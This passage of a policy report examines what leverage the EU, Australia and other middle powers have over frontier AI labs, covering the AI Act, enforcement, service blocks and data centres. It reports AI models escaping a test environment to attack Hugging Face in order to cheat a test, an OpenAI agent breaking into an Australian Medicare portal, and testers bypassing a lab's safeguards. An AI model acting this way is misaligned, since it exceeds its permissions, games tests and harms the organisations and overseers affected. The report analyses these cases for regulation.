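Anthropic earned about a third of its 2025 revenue outside the United States, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026), which cites the company's IPO documents. Its total revenue that year was $4.585 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*), so foreign customers paid about $1.5 billion. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, its revenue was $16.956 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term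 compute*). If a third of that also came from abroad, foreign customers paid about $5.7 billion in three months.

The EU accounts for only part of the foreign total, which also includes Britain, Japan, India and other countries. If the EU provides between a third and half of it, that would be 11% to 17% of Anthropic's revenue, or roughly $7.5 billion to $11 billion a year at the third-quarter rate. This range is a guess, but it is good enough to compare with the cost of complying.

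Usage figures make foreign markets look more valuable than they are. Malay Mail (2025) reported that nearly 80% of consumer use of Claude, Anthropic's model, came from outside the United States. But subscriptions brought in less than 20% of the company's revenue that year. OpenAI has a similar gap between users and income. It reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature in the six months to September 2025, and many of them paid nothing. TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) puts OpenAI's worldwide revenue for 2025 at $13.07 billion, and The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* shows how fast that revenue has grown.

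Compliance paperwork costs little compared with a lab's European revenue. A lab that employed 200 people on EU compliance at $500,000 each would spend $100 million a year, or about 1% of the European revenue estimated above. Changing the model itself could cost far more, because it might reduce profits everywhere. If Europe provided 15% of a lab's profit, the lab would do better to stay in the European market if the change cut its worldwide profit by 5%, but to leave if it cut that profit by 20%.

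The most a lab would pay is probably less than its European profit because, unlike Gazprom, it can replace European buyers by selling its computing capacity to others. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter on short-term compute, which it told investors costs significantly more than compute under its multi-year contracts. Without European customers, it could rent less of that compute or serve more customers elsewhere. Its revenue also rose by $5.4 billion from the second quarter to the third, two to three times what European customers would have paid in a quarter under the assumptions above.

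Anthropic's distributors have more to lose in Europe than Anthropic does. About 47% of Anthropic's 2025 sales went through partners such as Amazon and Google, which sell its models to their cloud customers. These partners have large European businesses, so they would probably take down a model that the EU had banned even if Anthropic wanted to fight the ban.

### Products that reached Europe late

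Companies have often delayed AI products in Europe or left out some features.

| Product | What happened in Europe | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | OpenAI withdrew it from Italy for four weeks in April 2023 | Order from Italy's privacy regulator |
| Google's Bard chatbot | Arrived in July 2023, two months after its release in 180 other countries and territories | Questions from Ireland's privacy regulator |
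| Meta's AI assistant | Arrived in March 2025, after Meta had paused the launch in June 2024 | Irish regulator's concerns about training on users' posts |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator | Arrived in February 2025, under three months late | OpenAI gave no detailed reason |
| Meta's Llama models that can process images | Meta's licences excluded EU users in 2024 and again in 2025 | Meta called European regulation unpredictable |

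These cases show that a lab can treat Europe separately when it wants to, and that losing a product for a few months is a real drawback of regulation. But they provide little evidence about safety conditions, because privacy law caused most of the delays and the changes that ended them were mostly local. To return to Italy, for example, OpenAI published clearer privacy notices, asked Italian users to confirm their age, and gave Europeans a form for objecting to the use of their data in training, but it did not change ChatGPT's underlying model.

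In April 2026 Anthropic released Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability, to a limited group of companies and withheld it from the general public everywhere, not just in the EU. After several weeks of talks, the European Commission welcomed "potential future access", according to ICT Business' *Anthropic Confidentially Submitted IPO Documents*. Techzine's *Claude's creator Anthropic overtakes OpenAI at the IPO game* reports that Anthropic then granted access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The Commission negotiated this access two months before its enforcement powers began. The access gave European authorities a chance to prepare their defences, but did not change how Anthropic built or guarded the model.

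### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act's strictest duties for model developers apply to general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk", meaning those capable of causing serious large-scale harm. The law presumes that a model qualifies if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53). The Commission can also designate models below that level.

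Every provider of a general-purpose model, with some exceptions for open-source models, must document how it works, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk. The provider must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and attack.

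These duties have applied since August 2025, though models already on sale by then have until August 2027 to comply. Because the law states them in a few sentences, the Commission had independent experts draft a Code of Practice that explains how to meet them. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show the Commission that it complies in some other way.

Under the Code's safety and security chapter, a lab works through roughly these steps:

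1. It writes a safety framework that explains how it will assess and manage risks, and sends it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.
2. For each model, it considers four specified dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control over the model. It must also look for others.
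3. It tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe each harm would be. It must involve independent outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or it has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.
4. It compares the results with limits it has set in advance. If the risk is too high, it must add safeguards, or delay or restrict the model.
5. It sends the AI Office a report justifying the decision to release. The report is normally due by the release date, with a short extension in some cases.
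6. After release it keeps monitoring the model and reports serious incidents. It has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

The fourth step largely determines how demanding the Code is. Each lab sets its own limits on acceptable risk, within general rules for defining them, so two labs could find the same danger and reach different decisions. The AI Office can challenge a lab's reasoning, but it has no official figure for how much risk is too much. The Code therefore mostly requires disclosure and outside testing. It leads to changes in a model only if the lab's own limits require them or the AI Office intervenes.

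### Who signed, and what was new

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and France's Mistral AI were among the companies that signed the whole Code in summer 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. None of the leading Chinese labs appeared on the Commission's first list of signatories.

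Four of the five leading American developers accepted the safety chapter a year before the EU could fine anyone, which suggests they expected it to be a small burden. Meta refused but kept its access to the European market, since signing is optional. The Act still binds Meta, which has to make its own case for how it complies.

Much of the Code's safety chapter was already familiar to the companies that signed. Anthropic published a safety framework in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024, all before the AI Act came into force. The Code's drafters borrowed from these documents, which partly explains why European rules resemble company practice.

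| | Common practice at leading labs before the laws | California's SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Published, and revised at will | Lab must publish it and follow it | Lab must also send it to the AI Office and explain changes |
| Safety report on a new model | Usually published, sometimes late | Lab must publish a summary at release | Lab must send a detailed report to the AI Office |
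| Outside testing | At the lab's choice | Lab must disclose the role of outside evaluators | Required, with exceptions |
| Serious incidents | Disclosed at the lab's choice | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | None | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

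The EU goes furthest beyond Californian law on outside testing, on what the regulator sees before or at release, and on penalties. The Act itself sets the penalties, so they also apply to companies that have not signed the Code.

The two systems are harder to rank on incidents. Schwab and colleagues cite a 2026 comparison by Gomez and others, which found that California's categories of "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents" have no direct counterpart in the EU. It also found that labs have no duty to report near misses, and that there is no procedure for adding up related incidents that are each too small to count. Both gaps matter for AI agents because a model that escapes from a test ten times without doing serious damage may never trigger a report.

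### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It had postponed other parts of the Act. For example, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), some users of high-risk AI systems now have until December 2027, instead of August 2026, to start assessing the systems' effects on fundamental rights. But the rules for general-purpose models, unlike the methane law, kept their original date despite American threats of tariffs over Europe's digital laws.

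The Commission can now demand documents, run its own tests on a model, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw the model in the EU. Refusing to answer a request for information is enough to incur a fine, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler describes a change of tone from the year before, when supervision had been very cooperative. The AI Office now expected companies to have checked whether the rules covered them, prepared their documents and either signed the Code or found another way to comply. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Mätzler saw this first-hand because his firm represents AI companies in dealings with the regulator.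 The AI Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could reveal things labs would prefer not to report.

The EU's first hard case came in July, when two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the models did this to cheat on the test. By mid-October the EU was looking into incidents at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

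In November the Commission sent the two companies more questions. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. As of early December 2026, the Commission had not announced any fine, order to change a model or restriction on sales.

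Four months is a short time in European enforcement. The Gazprom case took almost seven years from the first inspections to binding commitments. But labs replace their best models every few months, so even a decision reached in two years would probably concern a model no longer on sale. It could still influence later models if it changed how the company tests them.

Staffing will limit how much the Commission can check. The unit with the new powers had 36 people in July, while Anthropic alone had about 5,300. Uuk describes a November open letter to EU leaders whose signatories complained that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. The signatories, who included three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, wanted the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. They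 campaign for stricter rules, but they are right about this. If a lab sends the AI Office a report on tests it ran badly, a small team is unlikely to notice the problems unless it can repeat some of the tests.

The fines are also small relative to the labs' revenue. They are capped at 3% of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year. If the Commission counts the year before its decision, as it does in competition cases, a fine imposed in 2026 would depend on 2025 revenue. The cap would be about $138 million for Anthropic, or roughly 18 hours of revenue at its third-quarter rate, and about $392 million for OpenAI, or less than four days' revenue.

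The maximum fine Anthropic could face will rise to at least $1 billion in 2027, because its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion. The company might lose far more, $7.5 billion to $11 billion a year, if the EU shut it out of the market. The Commission's strongest source of leverage is therefore its power to restrict sales. Using that power would also take the model away from European companies that rely on it, the same difficulty that discouraged the EU from refusing methane-heavy gas.

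### Whether one model serves every market

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 to describe how companies adopt EU rules worldwide when following one standard is cheaper than following several. If this happens in AI, European rules could also make models safer for people in countries with less strict laws for developers. Otherwise, they may do little to protect Europeans from models used elsewhere.

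Schwab and colleagues set out both sides of the dispute over whether the AI Act will spread as the EU's data protection law did. Christoph (2026) doubts that it will. To comply with the data protection law, companies rebuilt the systems that stored and processed personal data, and then had little reason to run a weaker version elsewhere. An AI company can sell the same model everywhere and change only the documents, giving European customers a full risk assessment and everyone else the minimum. This adds little cost because the company has already paid to build the model, which is the expensive part.

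Christoph allows for an exception, in that frontier models might eventually have to change to meet EU requirements, and the EU could shape the models if it specified those requirements early enough. Iradukunda had gone further in 2025, arguing that the Code's safety measures operate on the model itself throughout. Customising a model for each market would then cost so much that the Code would become the worldwide minimum for companies that signed it.

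Each argument fits some of the Code's measures. Labs can easily confine reports and incident notices to Europe, since these go to the AI Office. The Code requires labs to publish only summaries, and only where necessary, so governments elsewhere may learn little.

Security is much harder to limit to the EU, because a thief who copies a model from a data centre in Iowa gets the same model that Europeans use. Testing is similar. Once a lab has paid outsiders to check whether its model can help design a pathogen, the result applies in every market. The lab could still ignore it outside Europe, but its staff would know, and a later accident would be hard to explain in court.

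Whether a safeguard applies outside Europe depends on how the lab implements it. Removing dangerous biology papers from the training data, or training the model to refuse certain requests, changes the product for everyone. But a lab can run a filter only in Europe, which leaves the model's dangerous knowledge available to customers elsewhere.

Both sides of the dispute underestimate the importance of timing. A lab can release a model in the United States first and in Europe once the paperwork is ready, as companies did with Bard and Sora. This lets it avoid both making a separate version and delaying release in its largest market. Europeans get the tested model a few weeks late, after everyone else has already been using it. A rule meant to prevent dangerous releases comes close to failing in this case, even if the final product is identical everywhere.

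Labs sell the same models in the EU and the United States, which could mean either that European rules have become the worldwide standard or that they require so little that no lab needs a separate version. A case in which the Code or the AI Office kept a lab from releasing a model as planned, and the lab then changed it for all its customers, would support the first explanation, but none is public. The Commission is pursuing a global agreement through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations rather than relying on the market to spread its standards.

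### Before release and inside the lab

Market rules apply most clearly when a company sells a product, but some of the greatest risks arise earlier. A lab may train a dangerous model, use it for months to write code and run experiments, and lose control of it or have it stolen before any customer uses it.

The AI Act has some influence before release. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed, or will pass, the threshold of 10^25 operations, which can happen before training ends. The Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with its main training run. The Code also calls for labs to plan lighter tests at set points during development, such as after a certain amount of training. A lab that intends to sell in Europe therefore has reason to prepare early, because it can't easily protect a model after someone has copied it.

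But these duties apply only if the lab eventually brings the model to the EU market. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on sale. An introductory passage in the law also says that a company's purely internal use of a model does not count as placing it on the market, unless that use is essential to a product for others or affects people's rights. A lab in California could keep its most capable model for its own research, sell a weaker one in Europe, and argue that EU law covers only the weaker one.

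The summer's incidents made the AI Act's scope a practical issue. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. The case for coverage is fairly strong if the model is already on sale in Europe, because the provider's duties continue throughout the model's life. It is less clear whether the Act covers an unreleased prototype. The exclusion for research does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, and the Commission might argue that an agent attacking a real company's servers falls outside the exclusion. The lab would answer that it never meant to run a real-world test. No court has ruled on this.

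The answer matters more as labs use AI to develop AI. Rijo reports that Anthropic told investors in its amended filing of 2 November that it "may imminently meet" its policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. The company's safety framework sets extra precautions for that point. A model used to develop AI could pose serious risks even if it never becomes a product.

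California's SB 53 is weaker than the EU's law in most respects, but it addresses internal use more directly. It requires the largest developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. This is a modest requirement, but it applies whether or not the developer plans to sell the model. California can regulate these companies because they operate there, while the EU's influence over them comes mainly from their desire to sell in its market.

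### What the law changed

The AI Act's clearest effect is to give a foreign regulator a legal right to information that labs used to share voluntarily. Companies that signed the Code have promised the AI Office a detailed safety report on each new model with systemic risk. OpenAI and Anthropic must also answer questions about their incidents or risk a fine. The EU has used its market to impose a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models, which no other middle power in the study by Schwab and colleagues has done.

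It is harder to show that the law has changed what labs do. The careful companies had frameworks and testing teams before the Act applied, and since January 2026 California has required frameworks and public reports anyway. The Act probably had more influence on companies that had done less. Musk's xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report and had missed its own deadline for a risk framework. It published both in August, weeks after signing the Code's safety chapter and days after the EU's duties began to apply. Critics in the United States had also been pressing xAI, and California was debating SB 53, so the timing suggests European influence but doesn't prove it.

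The Act had little to do with this summer's incidents becoming public. OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute published accounts of them in July, before the Commission could enforce anything. The Commission's later questions might reveal details that the companies left out, but so far the public has learned about the incidents mainly from the people who ran the tests.

The companies' complaints about regulation do not show that it has changed much either. Anthropic warned investors in a filing that tighter rules in Western countries could help competitors in less regulated places (Zhou 2026, *The China Clause*), but companies list almost every conceivable risk in such documents to protect themselves from lawsuits. Anthropic also continued to expand abroad, having announced plans in 2025 to triple its international workforce.

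The EU AI Act may do more to preserve existing precautions than to add new ones. A lab under pressure from a competitor can quickly relax a voluntary policy, but if it has signed the Code of Practice, it has to tell the AI Office what it changed and why, and the weaker framework may no longer satisfy Article 55. Safety staff can use these requirements to argue inside the company against weakening precautions, and Europe loses nothing while the lab complies. If a lab weakened its precautions anyway, the Commission would have to decide whether to restrict a model that European businesses were using every day.

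## What has a single country been able to obtain from frontier labs?

Most middle powers are much smaller markets than the EU and have to bargain with labs alone. Australia, with about 28 million people, is the best recent example of what such a country can get. In 2026 its government had a serious complaint against OpenAI and was preparing an AI law, while OpenAI and Anthropic both planned very large data centres that Australian authorities had yet to approve.

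### The Medicare breach

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament, describes the agent as an internal one without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

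The direct harm was small. OpenAI told the government that the agent had read parts of program files and settings, listed files on the server and created a small test file there. The company found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or other personal information. But OpenAI's agents entered at least four Australian government sites, including the portal, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026).

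The Prime Minister's office learned of the breach three months after it happened. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, up to 54 days after the event, while reviewing billions of past agent runs. The company then waited at least 29 days before emailing Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, which staff check once a day. The news took another nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute.

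A duty to report incidents promptly could have shortened the delay only by the month or so in which OpenAI knew about the breach but had not told anyone in Australia. OpenAI could not have reported the breach before noticing it, and noticing it sooner would have required closer monitoring of agents inside the company. Requiring that monitoring would fall under the most burdensome level of demand, limits on training or internal use. The Australian government was responsible for the last nine days of the delay.

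### What OpenAI offered

OpenAI apologised in September for the breach and for its slow response. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised again to a parliamentary committee on 6 October. He told the committee that staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and so had written to technical contacts, according to White in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*. Anthropic also appeared before the committee. Both companies had declined to send executives to a Senate hearing planned for the week before, citing short notice.

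Kwon also announced that OpenAI would now report data security incidents immediately and was introducing an "immediate intervention" system for cases where it finds that its agents are capable of unauthorised actions. The intervention system goes further than disclosure because it affects how OpenAI runs agents it has not released.

Australia got these promises with little legal power over the company. The breach may not have broken any Australian law, and Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that OpenAI will not face criminal penalties for it. But OpenAI had other reasons to tighten its controls, since its models had also attacked Hugging Face that summer and the EU was looking into its incidents. Australia cannot easily tell whether OpenAI has kept its promises, because the regulator that might check does not exist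 yet.

### What is law and what is proposed

The Australian government was planning AI legislation before it knew about the breach, but mostly to address other problems. Its July statement, *AI in Australia's interests*, promised legal standards for large data centres. Operators would have to underwrite their own new power supply, pay the full cost of connecting to the grid, reduce demand when the grid needed it, and use water efficiently.

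On 10 November it announced a plan aimed at the labs themselves. Frontier companies would have to:

- maintain security controls at every stage of developing and deploying a model
- identify and manage serious risks
- notify the government rapidly of incidents
- allow independent evaluation of their models
- publish their safety and security frameworks
- respond to new standards as the technology changes.

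A new regulator could penalise companies that broke these rules, for example by refusing independent checks or failing to report incidents quickly. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the AI Safety Institute would carry out the checks. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that the standards would apply to every frontier company that wants to operate in Australia, which would make them a condition of market access.

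The government also released 18 recommendations from a review of the Medicare breach, but not the review itself, and said it accepted them all. They are worded more cautiously than the ministers' announcement. The government would only have to "consider" mandatory reporting with a deadline, and officials would explore legal protection for developers that disclose incidents and near misses. Neither the EU nor California requires labs to report near misses. Another recommendation suggests a criminal offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing harm.

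| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Testing of frontier systems by the AI Safety Institute | Under way |
| Duty to report incidents | Proposed for legislation in 2027, no deadline for reports published |
| Duty to allow independent evaluation | Proposed for legislation in 2027 |
| Regulator and financial penalties | Proposed, amounts not published |
| "Failure to prevent" offence | Under consideration |
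| Power and water rules for data centres | Proposed for legislation in 2027 |
| AI safety condition on a data centre approval | None announced |

The testing began before the November plan. The Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities* mentions it among the institute's early work but does not name the systems or give results.

Labs have good reason to comply if Australia's parliament passes the plan. Much of it resembles the EU's Code of Practice, so a lab that already writes a safety framework and pays for outside tests to sell in Europe could reuse them in Australia. The extra cost might be worth paying even for a modest market. Australia would then benefit from the EU's earlier bargaining, at least on disclosure and outside testing.

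The requirement for security controls during development could be more demanding, and it addresses what went wrong in June. The EU's AI Act may not cover an unreleased prototype that escapes from a test. An Australian law could cover such a case explicitly, but Prime Minister Anthony Albanese did not answer directly when a reporter asked whether the Medicare breach would have violated the proposed rules.

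Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, argued that the companies are so wealthy that it is almost impossible to fine them enough, and called for the people in charge to be criminally liable. Personal liability would be a stronger deterrent for executives who live in or visit Australia. Enforcing it against those in California would depend on American cooperation, which is doubtful because the US government already objects to several Australian technology laws.

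Finding qualified staff could be another constraint. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find people able to test advanced models and investigate incidents. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* describes a regulator that would work with the AI Safety Institute on technical oversight, so both would need people with these skills.

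### The data centres

In December 2025 OpenAI joined the Australian company NextDC in planning a 612-megawatt data centre in Sydney. As of late September 2026, the New South Wales authorities were still waiting for planning documents and had not approved it.

Anthropic's project is more than three times as large. In September the Queensland premier, David Crisafulli, announced that the company would set up in a new digital park, according to Dunya News' *Anthropic signs deal for Australia data centre, govt says* (2026). The site would have a capacity of 2.16 gigawatts and cost A$32 billion. It could consume 47 gigawatt-hours a day, according to MacroBusiness' *New QLD data centre precinct set to consume one-quarter of state's electricity* (2026).

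The Queensland project passed a federal environmental check on 25 November but still needed a local council decision, according to Sean (2026), in *Western Downs Data Centre Clears Federal Check, Council Next*. Within days, the state government paused that decision until 2027, according to *Queensland pauses Anthropic-anchored data centre decision until 2027* (Constantin, 2026). The pause is for 60 working days. Le Monde Informatique's *Australie : le projet de centre de données d'Anthropic suspendu* (2026) attributes it to energy and water needs, opposition from residents, and the lack of suitable regulation.

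AI safety was not among the reasons, and neither the federal government nor the states have publicly made approval of either project depend on how OpenAI or Anthropic trains, tests or monitors its models. The closest thing to such a condition is an argument about "social licence", the idea that a company must show it benefits the community where it operates. After the Medicare breach, Abigail Boyd, a Greens member of the New South Wales parliament who chairs an inquiry into data centres, said the state should consider the social harms of AI when deciding planning applications.

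The pause shows that an Australian government will delay a frontier lab's investment when local voters object. Making safety a reason for delay would be harder because the states decide on planning and want the investment, while the federal government is writing the AI law. The federal government does have one power of its own over such investments, since Anthropic's project also needed clearance from the Foreign Investment Review Board.

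Australia has also kept the labs' interest despite refusing to let them train models on copyrighted work without permission. Anthropic's representative told parliament that getting agreements for all the content used in training would be "technically impossible", yet the company pursued the Queensland site. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a lab can train its models in another country and use an Australian data centre to run them.

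### Countries that blocked a service

A few governments have gone beyond proposals and cut off an AI service, usually under privacy or obscenity laws written for other purposes.

| Block | Demand | Duration | Concession | Level reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, ChatGPT, 2023 | A legal basis for using personal data, clearer notices, age checks | Four weeks | Notices, a form for objecting to use of data in training, age confirmation | Disclosure and a local change to the service |
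| Italy, DeepSeek, 2025 | Information about what data it collected and where it stored them | No end date in the order | None at the time | None |
| South Korea, DeepSeek, 2025 | Compliance with privacy law | About ten weeks, new downloads only | Korean privacy notice, a way to opt out of training, an end to some data transfers | Disclosure and a change in data handling |
| Malaysia, Grok, 2026 | An end to sexualised images of people without their consent | 12 days | Restrictions on image editing | Change to safeguards |
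| Indonesia, Grok, 2026 | The same | About three weeks | The same restrictions and a written commitment to the government | Change to safeguards |

Italy's privacy regulator acted against ChatGPT after a leak of users' data in March 2023. In April it listed its demands and gave OpenAI until the end of the month to meet them. OpenAI met enough of them to bring ChatGPT back to Italy two days before the deadline. The regulator fined the company €15 million in December 2024.

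DeepSeek, the Chinese lab, responded differently to Italy and South Korea. When Italy's regulator asked for information in January 2025, DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in the country and that European law did not apply to it. The regulator ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. In South Korea, DeepSeek admitted that it had paid too little attention to local law, appointed a representative and withdrew its app from the app stores while it made changes. The Korean regulator found that DeepSeek had been sending users' prompts to an affiliate of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. DeepSeek stopped in April and returned the app to the stores later that month.

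Neither country could block the DeepSeek model itself, because it was open-weight. An Italian company could still run it on its own computers or use it through an American cloud service. An open-weight developer therefore has less to lose when a government blocks its app, because the model can still be widely used in that country.

The Grok cases reached a higher level than the others. In January 2026, users of X, Elon Musk's social network, were using its chatbot, Grok, to produce sexualised images of real women and children. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia did so a day later. The Malaysian regulator had already warned the company twice and judged that it relied too much on users to report abuse. On 14 January X said Grok would no longer edit photographs on the network to show real people in revealing clothing. The restriction applied to all X users, not just those in South-East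 Asia.

Indonesia and Malaysia cannot take all the credit for the fix, because by then Britain's media regulator and California's attorney general had opened investigations and the EU was also pressing the company. The fix was also incomplete. Reuters journalists who tested Grok a few weeks later found that it still sometimes produced such images, even when they told it the subject had not consented.

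Indonesia and Malaysia could easily enforce their blocks on Grok because few businesses depended on it, users had plenty of other chatbots, and the public was angry. The company could also comply easily, since it needed to add filters rather than build a new model, and anyone with an account could check the result by asking for a picture. A government that wanted better protection against biological weapons would have none of these advantages if its hospitals and banks used the model every day.

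### When the company leaves

Canada's Online News Act shows what can happen when the compliance test fails. The 2023 law required the largest platforms to pay publishers for the news articles they carry. The government estimated that Google would owe about C$172 million a year and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, about C$62 million.

Meta blocked news for Canadian users in August 2023 instead of paying publishers. It said news made up less than 3% of what people saw in their Facebook feeds, and early figures showed little change in Canadians' use of Facebook after the block. The government demanded that Meta restore news during that summer's wildfires, when people needed information about evacuations, but Meta refused. The block was still in place more than two years later, and publishers had lost an important source of readers.

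Google had threatened to do the same but settled in November 2023 for C$100 million a year. Links to news are much more useful to a search engine than to a social network, so Google had more to lose. It still paid well under the original estimate, which suggests that its threat to leave gave it some bargaining power.

The Canadian law applied only to platforms that carried news, so Meta could escape it by dropping news while keeping the rest of its Canadian business. An AI safety law might create the same opening. If it covered only the most capable models, a lab could withhold those and keep earning income in the country from older ones. The Canadian law concerned payment rather than safety, though, and a lab's best model is worth far more to it than news was to Meta.

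### Access without a legal power

The United Kingdom had no law that could compel a lab to hand over a model, but in June 2023 the government announced that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had agreed to give it "early or priority access" to their models for safety research. That November it set up what is now the AI Security Institute, with initial funding of £100 million, and hired researchers from leading labs.

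The labs were slow to let the institute test models before release. Politico reported in April 2024 that most had not yet done so. Later that year, the institute and its American counterpart jointly tested an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release.

Testing led to changes in safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic both said in September 2025 that they had fixed weaknesses the British and American institutes found. Anthropic restructured part of its defences after testers discovered a method that could bypass them for many kinds of harmful request. Britain therefore obtained changes at the third level of demand by being useful to the labs. Its institute can find faults that a lab wants to fix anyway, and a government has classified knowledge about weapons that a private company lacks.

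This approach works only while the lab wants the help. Google gave the institute Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing it in March 2025, which a group of British politicians said broke the company's commitments. The institute could not have delayed the release. An organisation that depends on a lab's goodwill may also hesitate to publish findings that would embarrass the lab, although the institute's willingness to report incidents in its own tests is some evidence against this.

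Other countries may find Britain's access to frontier labs hard to copy. Britain started early, spent heavily and already had a large community of AI researchers around Google DeepMind in London. A lab gains much less from the tenth government tester than from the first, and each one takes up staff time and adds another place from which secrets could leak. Australia's planned duty to allow evaluation would give its institute a claim to access even if it were not the best tester.

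### What the wider record contains

Australia's lack of binding rules is typical of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped. Only 22% of the provisions in those jurisdictions are binding, and only the EU requires developers to evaluate their models. The data end on 30 July 2026, before Australia announced its plan.

Many of these governments have rules, at least on paper, that cover most of the relevant areas. Schwab and colleagues looked for provisions on assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting certain uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. Sixteen jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of these areas and eleven had them in all four, but only five had more than one provision in every area. The count gives a sentence in a strategy document the same weight as an article of a statute, so it makes the weaker systems look stronger than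 they are.

The binding rules often fit frontier models poorly. Three-quarters of the binding instruments do not define general-purpose AI, and four in five of the responsible bodies had mandates that predate it. The instruments' prohibitions cover uses of a system nearly four times as often as its capabilities. Regulators working under such rules usually have to wait until a service causes harm before acting against it, as Malaysia and Indonesia did with Grok.

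More demanding laws may be coming. Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the strictest obligations for providers among the twenty, and Brazil and Chile are legislating ahead of several G7 members. Kenya and Nigeria offer a lab much less revenue than Australia does, so their laws would be a harder test of whether a company will accept safety duties to stay in a small market.

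## Can states attach safety conditions to data centres, chips and chip-making equipment?

A country whose market is too small to influence a lab may still have spare electricity, or a factory that makes something every AI data centre needs. Its government can use the electricity as leverage by setting terms for companies that build on its territory, but to use the factory it has to restrict exports.

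### What a host controls

Before a company builds a data centre, it needs land, planning permission, a grid connection and often clearance from a foreign investment authority. The host government can attach conditions to any of these, or delay them, as Queensland did with Anthropic's project. But at that stage the company has spent little and can take the project to another country.

Once a company has built a data centre, leaving is expensive, which gives the host government more bargaining power. The economist Raymond Vernon called this shift the "obsolescing bargain" in 1971. Oil companies got generous concessions before they drilled, but in the 1970s many governments raised their share of the profits or took over the fields, which the companies could not move.

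Chips and other computing equipment make up more than half the cost of a data centre, and the owner could ship them out if the host country allowed it. They also go out of date within about five years, so the company must then decide whether to replace them. A host that imposes harsh new terms after construction may be left with an empty building. Investors often ask for contracts that protect them against changes in the law. A government that wants a safety condition should therefore write it into the original agreement.

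A lab can redirect users' requests to another data centre quickly, but only if it has spare capacity there. In March 2026 Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and one in Bahrain. Six months later, Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

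Even so, one foreign site is a small part of a leading lab's capacity. OpenAI reported having about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. The first 200 megawatts planned in Abu Dhabi would have added about a tenth to that, and that share shrinks as OpenAI expands elsewhere. Losing the site would slow service for some users but would not stop a training run in Texas.

### What recent hosting agreements contain

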